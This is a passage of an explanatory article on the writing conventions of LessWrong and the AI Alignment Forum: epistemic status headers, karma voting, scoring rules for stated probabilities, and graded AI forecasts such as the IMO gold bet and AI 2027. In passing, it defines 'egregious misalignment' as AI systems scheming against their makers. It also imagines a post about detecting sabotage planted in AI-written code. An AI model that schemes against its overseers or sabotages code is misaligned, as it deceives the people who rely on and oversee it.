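# Rationalist writing conventions in alignment forum posts

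## Alignment forum posts and where their conventions come from

Rationalist writing conventions are forms that readers of LessWrong, an online forum, and its offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, recognise and expect in a post. An author may open with an epistemic status, a short note on how confident they are in the post's claims and why. They may give a probability instead of writing "probably", name the crux of a dispute (the belief that, if reversed, would change their mind about it), or build a steelman, the strongest version of a view they do not share. Some authors say what evidence would change their mind, and some invite readers to criticise the post without the usual politeness. The conventions come from the rationalist community, a group of people and sites centred on LessWrong. Its members try to reason better by using explicit methods drawn largely from probability theory and psychology.

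AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them, and how to tell whether they do. Much of it concerns systems more capable than any now in use, so authors often have to argue and forecast where they cannot yet run experiments. A good deal of this work first appears as posts on the two forums, in the style described above. It is unclear whether that style makes the writing more honest and better calibrated, or mainly marks the writer as a member of the community.

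### Two sites with one database

The LessWrong team describe their site as a forum and community for improving human reasoning and decision-making. According to the LessWrong FAQ, the site's interest in AI goes back to its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. He also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, and his essays attracted readers who cared about both reasoning and AI. Much of the site is now about AI, and a reader commenting on its guide for new users pointed out that the guide presents the site as being about rationality while most of the posts are about AI.

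Anyone can open an account on LessWrong and submit a post. Moderators review each newcomer's first post or comment before it goes live, and they list the ones they reject on a public page, without usernames. LessWrong's *New User's Guide* warns that newcomers who write about AI face a higher bar than others.

The Alignment Forum is much narrower. Habryka (2018) presented it in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* as a hub for technical alignment research, built by the LessWrong team and opened after two months of public testing. According to the forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, between 50 and 100 members can post there without review, mostly researchers at organisations such as DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI, or their collaborators. To become a member, a candidate needs several existing members to be keen to see their work; working on alignment professionally is not enough. The team wrote the FAQ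 in August 2021 and the forum still displays it, so the rules presumably stand, though the number of members may be out of date.

The Alignment Forum and LessWrong share a database, and whatever a member posts on the Alignment Forum appears automatically on LessWrong. Members and administrators also promote LessWrong posts and comments that they think belong on the Alignment Forum. Non-members can submit posts to the Alignment Forum directly. These appear on LessWrong immediately, and administrators decide within three days whether to publish them on the Alignment Forum too. If they refuse, they explain why in at least a sentence.

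*The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership* is a complaint by an academic who had applied three times and heard nothing. In the discussion under it, an administrator explained that the Alignment Forum's content is a strict subset of LessWrong's and that its members are closer to curators than to authors. The team chose this design partly because almost all the researchers it consulted said they would not take part in an open forum, where they expected the quality to be low. Earlier alignment forums had also failed for lack of regular visitors, and many of the researchers the team most wanted already read LessWrong. The academic still had reservations. They had not wanted their review of interpretability research (work on what happens inside AI models) to appear only on a site that newcomers would take for a rationality forum, and they worried that calling oneself a rationalist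 now carries cultural and political information. The administrator agreed that this was a real drawback but thought it worth accepting. As a result of the design, alignment researchers who post on the Alignment Forum are also writing for LessWrong's readers, who bring LessWrong's expectations.

### Karma and comments in place of referees

A journal editor sends a manuscript to a few experts, and the author has to answer their objections before publication. On the forums, publication comes before review. The AI Alignment Forum team argue that immediate publication combined with a "distributed rating of quality" suits a young field better than journals and conferences do. They call that rating "peer review", with the quotation marks in the original.

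Readers rate posts by voting them up or down, and the rating is called karma. According to the LessWrong FAQ, an upvote should mean "I want to see more of this". The software ranks recent posts by score and age, so well-liked posts stay in view longer. An author's karma is the total their posts and comments have earned, and it determines how much their votes count. On the scale given by jimrandomh and other contributors to the site, an ordinary vote is worth 1 point, or 2 once the voter has 1,000 karma. A strong vote, cast by pressing the button for longer, is worth 1 point from a newcomer, 6 from a user with 1,000 karma, 9 from one with 10,000, and a maximum of 16 from one with 500,000.

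The Alignment Forum has a separate karma score, which only users with voting rights on the forum can change. LessWrong shows this score beside an omega sign. During the system's public test, one commenter on LessWrong's *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* objected to the "explicit status stratification".

Readers use comments to give the reasons that a score leaves out. A critical comment resembles a referee's report, except that anyone can read it and the author can reply publicly and revise the post. Comments also have a separate agreement vote, so readers can upvote a good argument even if they reject its conclusion.

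Voting is a fast and unusually open filter, but it differs from refereeing. People upvote what they want to see more of, and they need not have checked the proof or rerun the code. Nobody has to comment. Votes count for more when they come from people whose earlier writing the same readers liked, so a high score can reflect sound work, a good fit with local taste, or both. The bar is not simply lower, though, since the academic who complained about membership had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than a post onto the Alignment Forum.

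The forums also welcome less finished work than a journal would. The FAQ's rule of thumb is that any thought worth raising with a colleague in the lab is worth posting. When the team asked 34 early users to rate, from 1 to 5, what they wanted to read, informal discussion of research methods and background assumptions scored 4.1, nearly the same as new machine-learning research at 4.2. Readers therefore find proofs and hunches side by side, with no editor to label them. An epistemic status, the author's note on how firm a claim is, can help readers tell them apart, though it would have little practical use in a journal.

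### From the Sequences to the present guide

The link between these habits and AI safety is older than either forum. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky started a mailing list around 2001 and grew frustrated that people on it could not reason in ways he thought obvious. He tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. He then worked on AI safety himself, made less progress than he had hoped, and turned to teaching the reasoning skills he believed such research required.

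In 2006 Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and others started the blog Overcoming Bias, and by 2009 Yudkowsky had written the roughly 700 posts that readers call the Sequences. Their lessons include holding beliefs as probabilities rather than as yes or no, asking what a belief leads one to expect to observe, and looking for places where one might be wrong. The *New User's Guide* cites Yudkowsky's 2014 estimate that 60% of the Sequences was standard material, 15% was original, and the rest could be found elsewhere with some effort. He founded LessWrong in 2009 for the community that had formed around the posts.

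A second channel was face-to-face training. Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in 2012, and its workshops turned advice about reasoning into exercises. The *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* records that Salamon announced a new focus on AI safety in December 2016. That month she also described a planned spin-off that would host double crux conversations, in which two people who disagree look for a belief that both their opinions depend on. It was meant for people in or near effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good by using reason and evidence), including some in technology and academia. CFAR still runs workshops, now with around eight part-time curriculum developers.

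LessWrong nearly died in 2015 and 2016. The site's own history describes a steady decline in those years, after which a team under Oliver Habryka rebuilt it on new code in 2017. The Alignment Forum launched in 2018, within a culture that already had established writing conventions.

These conventions are now partly written down. The *New User's Guide* recommends stating a chance of 1% or lower where other people would say "extremely unlikely". It describes a community whose members try to focus on what would change their minds and applaud anyone who admits a mistake. According to the guide, moderators are more likely to approve a first post that shows a grasp of the site's fundamentals, including probabilistic reasoning. Raemon, a moderator, told a newcomer in the comments on the LessWrong welcome page that much academic work does not fit the site because it lacks certain background assumptions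 about how to reason and argue.

A newcomer therefore has a reason to learn the forms whether or not they improve anyone's thinking. In a footnote, the guide contrasts LessWrong's idea of belief, as something that shapes what a person expects to observe, with belief as a signal of group affiliation. But an author who accepts LessWrong's idea can still signal affiliation by how they phrase it.

### A post with its parts labelled

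Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, wrote a reply to a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The reviewer was a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. Harms posted the reply on LessWrong and copied it to the forum of the effective altruism movement. These are some of its parts:

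| Words in the post | What the author is doing |
|---|---|
| "I'm Max Harms, alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute" | Disclosing an interest in an opening note: the book's authors belong to his own institute |
| "regardless of whether I agree with the bottom line" | Judging the reviewer's reasoning apart from the conclusion, as the two votes on comments do |
| "smart, substantive, and clearly engaging in good faith" | Showing charity to an opponent before disagreeing |
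| "a credence in extinction" | Quoting the opponent's view as a probability (a credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim) |
| "skeptics of AI x-risk" | Using community shorthand, here for existential risk, without explanation |

The opening note is where an epistemic status often goes, but it describes the writer without stating how sure he is. *Dialogue*, a written conversation about whether there is a "natural abstraction" of good, opens instead with a disclaimer that nobody edited the text afterwards. The two participants then plan to state their theses, question each other until each understands the other's position and its likely blind spots, and only then debate, looking for "concrete cruxes".

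Posts from 2026 continue the pattern. LessWrong.ru, a Russian-language site that republishes LessWrong's feed, carries a technical post on a result from Mikhail Mironov's summer fellowship at PIBBSS, an AI safety research programme. The post opens under the heading "Epistemic Status and Contributions", which combines a rationalist convention with the statement of who did what found in scientific papers. The title of another post in the feed, from June 2026, expresses sympathy for both sides of the debate over "egregious misalignment" (AI systems that scheme against the people who made them), and the post opens by describing each side's view.

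### Honest, calibrated, and a sign of membership

A text is honest if it states what the author believes. An author is calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right. For example, about 70% of the claims they make with 70% confidence should turn out to be true. A form of writing is a sign of membership if readers can tell from it which group the author belongs to.

A stated probability can be honest, calibrated, and a sign of group membership at the same time. Suppose a researcher writes that a training method has a 70% chance of failing on larger models. The number is honest if it matches what the researcher believes. It is calibrated if about seven in ten of the researcher's other 70% claims have held up, which a reader can check only against a record of many forecasts. It is also a sign of membership because readers recognize the community where people write this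 way.

An author can also be honest without being well calibrated, or the reverse. A researcher who sincerely reports 95% confidence and turns out right half the time is honest but badly calibrated. One who copies a well-founded forecast from respected colleagues without believing it may be well calibrated but is not honest. Calibration need not matter when an author names a crux, since they can do so without stating any level of confidence. The academic who worried about being associated with rationalists used this LessWrong idiom in the same exchange, writing "I think my crux here is how passive this feels", meaning that outsiders could only post on LessWrong and hope for promotion. From this, the administrator could tell which change would meet the complaint.

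## Epistemic status headers

*Epistemic status*, a 2022 explainer on the EA Forum (the effective altruism movement's discussion site), defines the header, following Urban Dictionary, as a short disclaimer at the top of a post about how confident the author is, how much reputation they would stake on the post, and what tests its thesis has passed.

That definition covers several kinds of information, and readers disagree about which of them a header is meant to convey. In an exchange on LessWrong, one user argued that an epistemic status gives the reasons for someone's confidence, not its degree. "It's written in a textbook" would qualify, even though it doesn't indicate how sure the speaker is. Another user replied that a status usually includes the degree as well, and was 65% confident of being right. Both then cited the explainer's dozen or so sample headers. None gives a probability, which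 supported the first user's view, but the second counted ten that mention confidence or uncertainty in words.

The samples support both users because authors put at least four different things in a header:

- how confident they are that the main claim is true
- what grounds they have, such as an experiment, a textbook or a year in the job
- how much effort they made, in hours worked, sources read or people consulted
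- how far they endorse the text, which may be a considered opinion, an idea on trial or an old essay they no longer believe

An author's confidence in a claim and the grounds for it can vary independently. Someone can work on a question for a month and end up only 50% confident in an answer, or be nearly certain of something after reading one page of a textbook. Readers who know only how confident the author is have to trust the author's judgement, but knowing the grounds lets them form their own.

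### From muflax's tags to the forums

The practice began as a way to mark endorsement. A blogger called muflax had changed their mind about some old texts and did not want to delete them, but worried that visitors would take them for current opinions. *Epistemic State* (muflax, 2011), which is itself tagged "believed", explains that muflax tagged each text to show whether they still believed it, believed part of it or had never believed it.

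Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, turned the tag into a measure of confidence. Gwern writes in *About This Website* that the idea came from muflax. Gwern kept a few of the original labels, including "fiction" and "emotional", but replaced the degrees of belief with eight words that run from "certain" through "possible" to "impossible". The words come from the Kesselman list, which draws on the vocabulary of American intelligence reports. Gwern uses the scale to rate either how well supported an essay is or how likely its ideas are to be right. Separate tags record how finished the page is and, from 0 to 10, how important its topic is. Gwern may therefore consider an essay probably wrong even if it is finished and its topic is important.

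Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, made the header popular and dropped the scale. Appleton, who describes the header as a pattern for online writing, quotes several of his. In one he calls the post "total conjecture", and in another he rates the post as pretty good but doesn't claim the idea is new. According to quanticle, a commenter on Raemon's *[Feature Idea] Epistemic Status* (2018), Alexander took the idea from Gwern and used it mainly as a disclaimer on very speculative posts. Other rationalists then copied the free text and, in quanticle's view, treated it as a licence for jokes.

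By November 2016, the LessWrong moderator Raemon thought the header had reached a "critical mass of adoption". It also spread to personal blogs. In *Epistemic Status*, Krycho credits the idea to LessWrong, Slate Star Codex and Sarah Constantin's blog. He commits to using the header on controversial posts and wherever readers might mistake his level of confidence, but does not expect to put it on every post. Between February and April 2025, eight LessWrong posts linked to the EA Forum explainer, presumably to explain their own headers. Five were about lock-in, the risk that some state of the world becomes very hard to reverse. The 2026 post on Mikhail Mironov's result also has a header.

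Nobody appears to have published a count of how many posts on either forum now use headers, but one EA Forum user described adoption there as spotty.

### Notes on effort, and notes throughout a report

Raemon (2016), in *Epistemic Effort*, proposed that authors report the steps they took to check a claim instead of how confident they felt. The first suggested steps are having "thought about it musingly" and setting a five-minute timer to look for flaws. Later steps include talking with people whose judgement the author respects, reviewing the literature and running a randomised trial. Raemon hoped that easy first steps would help people form the habit, and that seeing others report their efforts would encourage them to do more. The post's own effort note listed five minutes of serious thought, some thought about an empirical test, 45 minutes of writing, and more than 80% confidence that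 the idea was worth trying. Raemon had planned two quick paragraphs, but wrote a longer post after deciding partway through to follow the proposal's advice.

Reporting effort has an advantage over writing "fairly confident", because an author can do it accurately without being well calibrated. But one commenter pointed out that five minutes from the economist Robin Hanson may be worth more than five hours from an average economics student. Raemon replied that readers who know Hanson can allow for that, and that a bare "pretty confident" from Hanson and from the student would be no easier to compare. Another commenter worried that people having a slow day would be embarrassed to admit how long a post took them. A third, Lumifer, objected that someone can work hard on a theory without ever comparing it with evidence, and wanted authors to state how hard their idea would be to prove wrong, from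 "trivial" to "never".

Muehlhauser asked for much the same information, but throughout a report. His guide *Reasoning Transparency* appeared in December 2017 on the website of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. It starts from the question of how far readers should change their minds in response to an analysis. Muehlhauser advises authors to open with a summary that links to the supporting sections and to point out which considerations matter most. For each major claim, they should indicate how confident they are and what kind of support they have. His many examples of support include careful study of papers the author is qualified to judge, a quick skim of papers the author is not qualified to judge, a vague impression from conversations, and a source the author can no longer remember.

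His examples show how little space this can take. In a report on treatments for insomnia, he introduced a claim about a device for measuring sleep with "Supposedly (I haven't checked)". He also described the report's list of about 70 systematic reviews as fairly complete. In a footnote, he said he was 70% confident that he had missed fewer than five, and he specified the date and type of review that would count, so readers can check his estimate by searching for others.

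Someone who quotes a claim is also more likely to copy a note beside it than a header. But writing these notes takes more work. Muehlhauser's extreme case is a charity review with 125 endnotes by the evaluator GiveWell, and he thinks most analysts should not go that far. One blogger who put a probability on every major claim soon gave up because it was tiring.

### Permission to publish

Zuegel (2018) defends headers in *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing*. Readers had praised her for stating her epistemic status, which she found hilarious because she had started doing it as a "hack" to publish half-baked ideas. She had once written an essay claiming that totalitarian government might make sense in a very small state such as Singapore. She had researched it well but could argue the opposite equally well, so she left it unpublished for years. When a friend asked about it,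 she noticed that she was happy to discuss the idea in conversation, where she could add that she doubted it. A header let her add that doubt on her blog too.

Zuegel's motive does not make her headers dishonest. If she doubts a claim and says so, readers are better informed than they would be by a confident essay, and they get to read an argument that would otherwise have gone unpublished. Rice makes a similar point in *Belief* about his own website, which uses Gwern's scale. Publishing a page normally implies that the author believes it firmly enough to make it public, and this discourages people from publishing unconventional ideas. A tag weakens that implication but, as Rice concedes, does not remove it, since a hostile reader can still hold it against an author for publishing a heresy marked "unlikely".

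Headers can also affect the prose below them. Raemon mentions a post by Sarah Constantin that sounded much more confident than she was. When readers complained, she said she found it harder to think while trying to sound modest enough. A header would have let her keep the forceful prose and state her doubts separately. In one of the EA Forum samples, the author removed "most weasel words for clarity" and warned readers not to mistake the result for confidence. Gwern's website now pairs headers with unhedged prose as a rule, and its 2026 *style guide* calls for Kesselman words wherever a probability is needed. Gordon Seidoh Worley, a commenter on Raemon's proposal, would rather have authors learn to write better and express uncertainty in the text. For him, finding words that match his confidence is part of working out what he thinks.

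The explainer also describes a benefit for groups. Suppose Carol believes a claim because Alice and Bob do, and Alice and Bob become more confident when they see that Carol agrees. If Bob only copied Alice, all three are relying on Alice's evidence, though they appear to have reached the same view independently. If their headers gave reasons for their beliefs, readers could see this, because Bob would write "mainly because Alice thinks so". Headers that give only a confidence level could make the problem worse, since all three would honestly report higher confidence.

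### What a reader can do with a header

A useful epistemic status header changes what the reader does next and makes a claim that could turn out to be wrong. The headers below are real, and those listed without a name come from the explainer.

| Header | What a reader could do | Could it prove wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| "Pretty confident. But also, enthusiasm on the verge of partisanship" | Look for evidence the author left out | Hardly, as "pretty confident" fits almost any outcome |
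| One year in a junior consulting job, five projects, other firms may well differ | Trust the account of those projects and ask people at other firms before generalising | Yes, other consultants could report whether their work differs |
| "I spent only around 5 hours on the work test" | Treat gaps as things the author had no time for | Only about the hours, which outsiders cannot check |
| "High confidence about my own experience, mid-high confidence that it generalizes" (Zuegel) | Accept the story but question the advice | The advice could fail for other bloggers, though "mid-high" has no agreed value |
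| ">80% confident this is worth trying and seeing what happens" (Raemon) | Add an effort note to their next post | Only with an agreed test of "worth trying", such as the survey of users Raemon suggested |
| "Divine revelation" | Nothing | No |

The junior consultant's header is more informative than Raemon's, which is the only one in the table that gives a probability. The consultant never claims to be right but tells readers exactly where the evidence ends, while Raemon gives 80% for an undefined outcome. The statement of contributions in the 2026 post on Mironov's result has a more practical use, which is to show readers whom to ask about the mathematics.

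Another of the explainer's samples reads "Writing off-the-cuff about issues I haven't thought about in a while", and its author asks for feedback. The reader learns that the post may be out of date, but not which parts are weak or what the author would bet on. Suppose it stood above a post arguing that a method for finding sabotage in AI-written code will stop working as models improve. An informative version might be:

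> Epistemic status: I wrote this in two hours and have read nothing on the subject since 2024. I am about 70% confident that the method will miss more than half the planted bugs in code from the next generation of models. My main evidence is an experiment I ran on two small models (section 2). My explanation of the result (section 3) is a guess, and I would most like criticism there.

The invented author is no more confident than the original one, but a reader now knows to look for recent work, can repeat the experiment, and can reject the explanation without rejecting the result. When the next models come out, someone can plant bugs and count how many the method misses.

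### Jokes, disclaimers and labels that cover too much

Many headers are less helpful than that, and some aren't meant to be helpful. quanticle ignores most of them as a "bonus field" in which authors show how witty they are, and Raemon agreed in 2018 that witty headers had become more common over the previous year. *Epistemic status*, a set of poems on LessWrong, begins with one made entirely of mock headers, including "this post would've been a peer-reviewed paper if I had any intellectual peers", and readers added their own in the comments. The joke depends on knowing the form well, and people who don't can feel shut out. A newcomer who kept running into headers wrote under Raemon's proposal that they seemed illegible and gave the impression "I don't know what these people are doing, so I can't really participate".

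Adam Zerner, another commenter, defended the looser headers. Even the word "casual" suggests to him that the author did little research and is only moderately confident. He added that anyone can skip a joke. Said Achmiz replied that reading so much into one word takes a lot of shared background, which suits a close-knit group better than a public site. The explainer's remedy is to link "epistemic status" to a definition. A commenter there preferred to replace the jargon with "How sure I am of this".

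Blanket disclaimers are a more serious problem, because they look responsible. The explainer warns that a line such as "these are just rough thoughts" can leave authors falsely confident that they have qualified their claims enough, while readers accept the conclusions anyway, especially from someone with status. One forum user reasoned that people often remember a claim but forget where they read it, so they are likely to forget the disclaimer too. The journalist Ezra Klein worried that a "60%" header above 5,000 words of aggressive argument may make the author seem so rational and self-critical that readers believe the argument more.

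These are plausible guesses, but no experiment seems to have compared readers who saw a post with its header to readers who saw it without. The nearest evidence comes from studies of how readers take hedges and caveats in other kinds of writing. Until someone runs such an experiment, it is sensible to follow the explainer's advice that an author who is very unsure of a claim should say so more than once in the body of the post.

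A single header also works poorly for a post whose claims deserve different levels of confidence. An alignment post may contain a proof, an experiment on one model and a forecast about models that do not exist yet. "Medium confidence" is too low for the proof and probably too high for the forecast. The explainer suggests separate notes for separate sections, which takes less work than annotating every claim as Muehlhauser does. Zuegel's header partly addresses the problem by separating her own experience from the general lesson.

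### The proposal for a standard field

In August 2018, Raemon suggested adding an epistemic status field to LessWrong's post submission form. Authors would choose "Exploratory", "My Best Guess" or "Authoritative", or leave the field empty, and could add a comment in their own words. The choice was partly meant to guide replies. Readers would brainstorm playfully on an exploratory post, seriously criticize a best guess, and inspect the evidence for the strong claim in an authoritative post. Raemon wanted the site to earn a reputation for sound reasoning without losing the loose early stage in which people form ideas.

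quanticle supported the plan on condition that authors could not write whatever they liked, and would have allowed perhaps 140 characters of explanation after a fixed choice. Fixed categories let readers compare posts and let software filter them. Vladimir Nesov compared them to a multiple-choice test in which every answer is slightly wrong. With free text instead, he thought, the field would be little more than a reminder. quanticle accepted that authors would lose nuance but thought readers would gain from it. Other commenters raised practical difficulties. Authors who copied posts from their own blogs would have to add the label separately, and when someone asked whether Raemon had tried the labels on a sample of existing posts, the answer was no. A later commenter wanted a further label for machine-generated text.

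The labels also mix different kinds of information. "Exploratory" describes a stage of work, "My Best Guess" a degree of belief, and "Authoritative" both confidence and the evidence behind it. A physicist's best guess about a proof and a newcomer's best guess about the year 2040 would get the same label. Raemon did not intend the field to convey precise confidence, and mentioned that the team was considering a separate feature for that. It would let authors mark individual claims in a post and attach probabilities to them, and other users could add their own.

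## Stated probabilities and calibration

An author who gives a claim a 70% probability also gives its negation 30%. If they mean the number, they should consider $70 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim comes true. One false claim doesn't prove the estimate wrong, because about three in ten claims given 70% should turn out false. To judge the number, a reader needs a clear description of the event, a rule for scoring it, and a record of the author's other forecasts.

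### Why scoring rules reward honesty

The best-known rule is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

(p − outcome)²

Here p is the stated probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. An answer of 50% always scores 0.25.

Suppose an author's real credence is q but they publish p. The score they should expect, given what they believe, is

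q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on what the author publishes. The term before it is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the author expects the lowest, and therefore best, score from publishing what they believe. An author whose credence is 70% expects a score of 0.21 from publishing 70%, 0.25 from publishing 90%, and 0.30 from publishing 100%.

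Squaring the error removes the incentive to exaggerate. If the penalty were the distance between p and the outcome, the same author would expect a penalty of 0.42 from publishing 70% and only 0.30 from publishing 100%.

The logarithmic score depends on the probability the author gave to what actually happened. As a penalty in bits, it is −log₂ of that probability: nothing for 100%, 1 bit for 50%, 2 bits for 25%. The expected penalty is

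−q log₂ p − (1 − q) log₂(1 − p)

The slope of the penalty has the same sign as p − q, so the penalty falls as p rises towards q and grows once p passes q. It is again lowest when the writer honestly states q.

The Brier and logarithmic rules differ most on rare events. If one author gives an event a 1% probability, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier scores are almost the same (0.98 and 0.998), but their logarithmic penalties are 6.6 and 10 bits. An author who said 0% would receive an infinite logarithmic penalty. This is an argument for using the logarithmic rule in alignment, where people worry about unlikely disasters.

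Both rules give people a reason to be honest only if they expect to be scored and care about the result. Neither forum counts these scores toward karma. Readers vote on a post when they read it, usually long before its forecasts can be checked.

### Calibration and resolution

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still tell readers nothing useful. Suppose three researchers forecast which of ten safety methods will work on larger models, and five do.

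| Forecaster | Forecasts | What happened | Average Brier score | Average log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% for all ten | 5 of 10 worked | 0.25 | 1.00 bits |
| Ben | 80% for five methods, 20% for the other five | 4 of the first five worked, and 1 of the others | 0.16 | 0.72 bits |
| Chloe | 95% for Ben's first five, 5% for the others | Same as for Ben | 0.18 | 0.92 bits |

Ana is calibrated, but her forecasts don't help in choosing a method because they have no resolution. Resolution is the extent to which forecasts separate the events that happen from those that don't. Ben's forecasts are calibrated and have resolution. Chloe is overconfident, since only 80% of the claims she gave a 95% probability came true, but she sorts the methods just as well as Ben, and her forecasts are still better than Ana's.

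The Brier score combines calibration and resolution. When half the events happen, it starts from 0.25. Ben's and Chloe's resolution subtracts 0.09 from each of their scores, and Chloe's overconfidence adds (0.95 − 0.80)², or about 0.02, to hers. An author who claims good calibration may therefore have achieved it by staying near 50% or choosing easy questions.

### The Olympiad forecasts

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in public about how soon an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the annual contest for school students. Christiano published the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He put the probability at less than 8%, and Yudkowsky at more than 16%, that an AI built before the contest could win gold under its time limits in at least one of the years from 2022 to 2025.

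In a clarification on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on the prediction-market site Manifold, Christiano explained that he first put the probability under 4%, then raised it after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. Solving four of the six problems is sometimes enough for gold, and some types of problem suit machines, so a developer with several attempts might get an easy year. He kept 4% for a separate forecast that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem, usually number 6.

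The two men had also used different deadlines. Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, several months after the last contest. Christiano wanted to use the contest itself because it was more precise.

Yudkowsky's forecast of "at least 16%" committed him to less than it appeared to. Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than a factor of two in credit if an AI won, and wrote that in that case Yudkowsky should publish a higher number beforehand and accept a bigger loss if no AI won. After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano treated the forecast as exactly 16%.

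In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together reached the silver-medal standard after two to three days of computation. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the next year's system solved five of the six problems within the time limit and scored 35 out of 42. IMO coordinators graded it by the criteria they use for students. Willison noted on his blog that OpenAI's system got the same score on the same five problems. According to a commenter under Christiano's post, the Manifold market resolved to yes and Christiano confirmed it. His 4% forecast looks better, since neither company's system solved problem 6.

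| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Brier score | Log penalty | Brier score if no AI had won | Log penalty if no AI had won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 | 3.64 bits | 0.01 | 0.12 bits |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 | 2.64 bits | 0.03 | 0.25 bits |
| Someone who answers 50% to everything | 50% | 0.25 | 1.00 bits | 0.25 | 1.00 bits |

Yudkowsky scored better than Christiano, but both did worse than someone who always says 50%. A commenter who had posted 30%, and offered little more than intuition when asked why, scored 0.49 and also beat them both. These scores don't show that the commenter, or the person who always says 50%, understands AI best.

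Yudkowsky gave the outcome twice the probability that Christiano did (0.16 ÷ 0.08), so it doubles the odds in Yudkowsky's favour. A reader who trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, and one who favoured Christiano by four to one should still favour Christiano, but by two to one. If no AI had won, the odds would have shifted towards Christiano by a factor of only 1.1 (0.92 ÷ 0.84). Starting from equal trust, it would take seven independent results as favourable to Yudkowsky as this one to pass a hundred to one.

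Even two to one may be too much weight to give the winner. Christiano first wrote that the winner should get that weight, then moved the remark to a footnote after a commenter suggested a factor nearer 1.05. Each man had spent a few hours at most on the question, so the result tested quick guesses about a contest more than their theories of AI. Christiano thought other questions bore more directly on those theories, but the two could not find one they disagreed about.

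### Longer records on AI

A survey of many forecasters provides more evidence than one bet. In the AI Digest survey about 2025, respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached only 81%. The same people underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two, so no single correction for "hype" would have fixed both forecasts.

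In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Epoch AI advises forecasters as a group not to revise their views much in response to having overshot. Individual forecasters may have more to learn. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict faster benchmark progress than those who expected it later. Respondents could hold one view without the other, since someone can expect high scores soon and still think the tests are a poor guide to general ability.

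These figures show how close people came to a quantity. They don't measure calibration, which would take each person's probabilities or ranges as well.

*2025 in AI predictions*, a LessWrong post, checks individuals' public forecasts. Aidan McLau gave 60% to one of OpenAI's o-series models solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics during 2025. None did, which makes his Brier score 0.36. Elon Musk said that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human, which the post calls mostly false but hard to evaluate because AI abilities are so uneven. Replacing "probably" with a number would not have helped much, because "smarter" was the vaguer word. Victor Taelin gave no probability but offered to bet up to 100,000 that his company, HOC, would have AGI by the end of the year. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could, so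 it was easy to see that he was wrong.

Such a list is not a fair sample of anyone's judgement, since people publish the forecasts they think are interesting. AI 2027 is more systematic. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published this month-by-month story of how superhuman AI might arrive in April 2025. On the AI safety podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026), co-author Eli Lifland said the story involved a trade-off, because vague claims are more likely to be true but a detailed hypothesis can be worth working through even when it is unlikely.

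The group graded its own work in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each measurable prediction, the graders estimated how fast reality had moved compared with the story, with 1 meaning exactly on pace. The overall result was about 0.65. Some of the components were:

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
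| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time | Path from the group's forecasting model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |

The 0.65 figure depends on how the graders combined these measures. Averaging all 15 predictions equally gives 0.75, and the median is 0.84. The group preferred to average over categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considers a less central sign of progress. That is reasonable, but the group was grading its own forecasts. Readers can use the published spreadsheet to weight the predictions differently.

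The qualitative predictions were harder to assess, but the graders judged most of them to be on pace. One reader objected that the story described AI companies updating their models "frequently" without saying how often. The reader had taken this to mean daily or weekly training on new text, while the graders counted more frequent releases as a success.

The story follows one possible course of events, and none of its authors thought 2027 was the median year for its main event, so a pace of 0.65 does not mean that they were 65% right or badly calibrated. To judge their calibration, readers would have to score the probabilities the authors gave for many dates and outcomes.

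### The timeline model and its critic

The AI Futures Project also published the model behind the dates. The model forecast when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, criticized the model in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

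The simpler of the model's two methods extended a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR tracks the length of the tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete. AI 2027's authors started at 15 minutes and assumed that the length would double in 4.5 months. They gave roughly 40% to 45% probability to a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for endlessly many doublings is then

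4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

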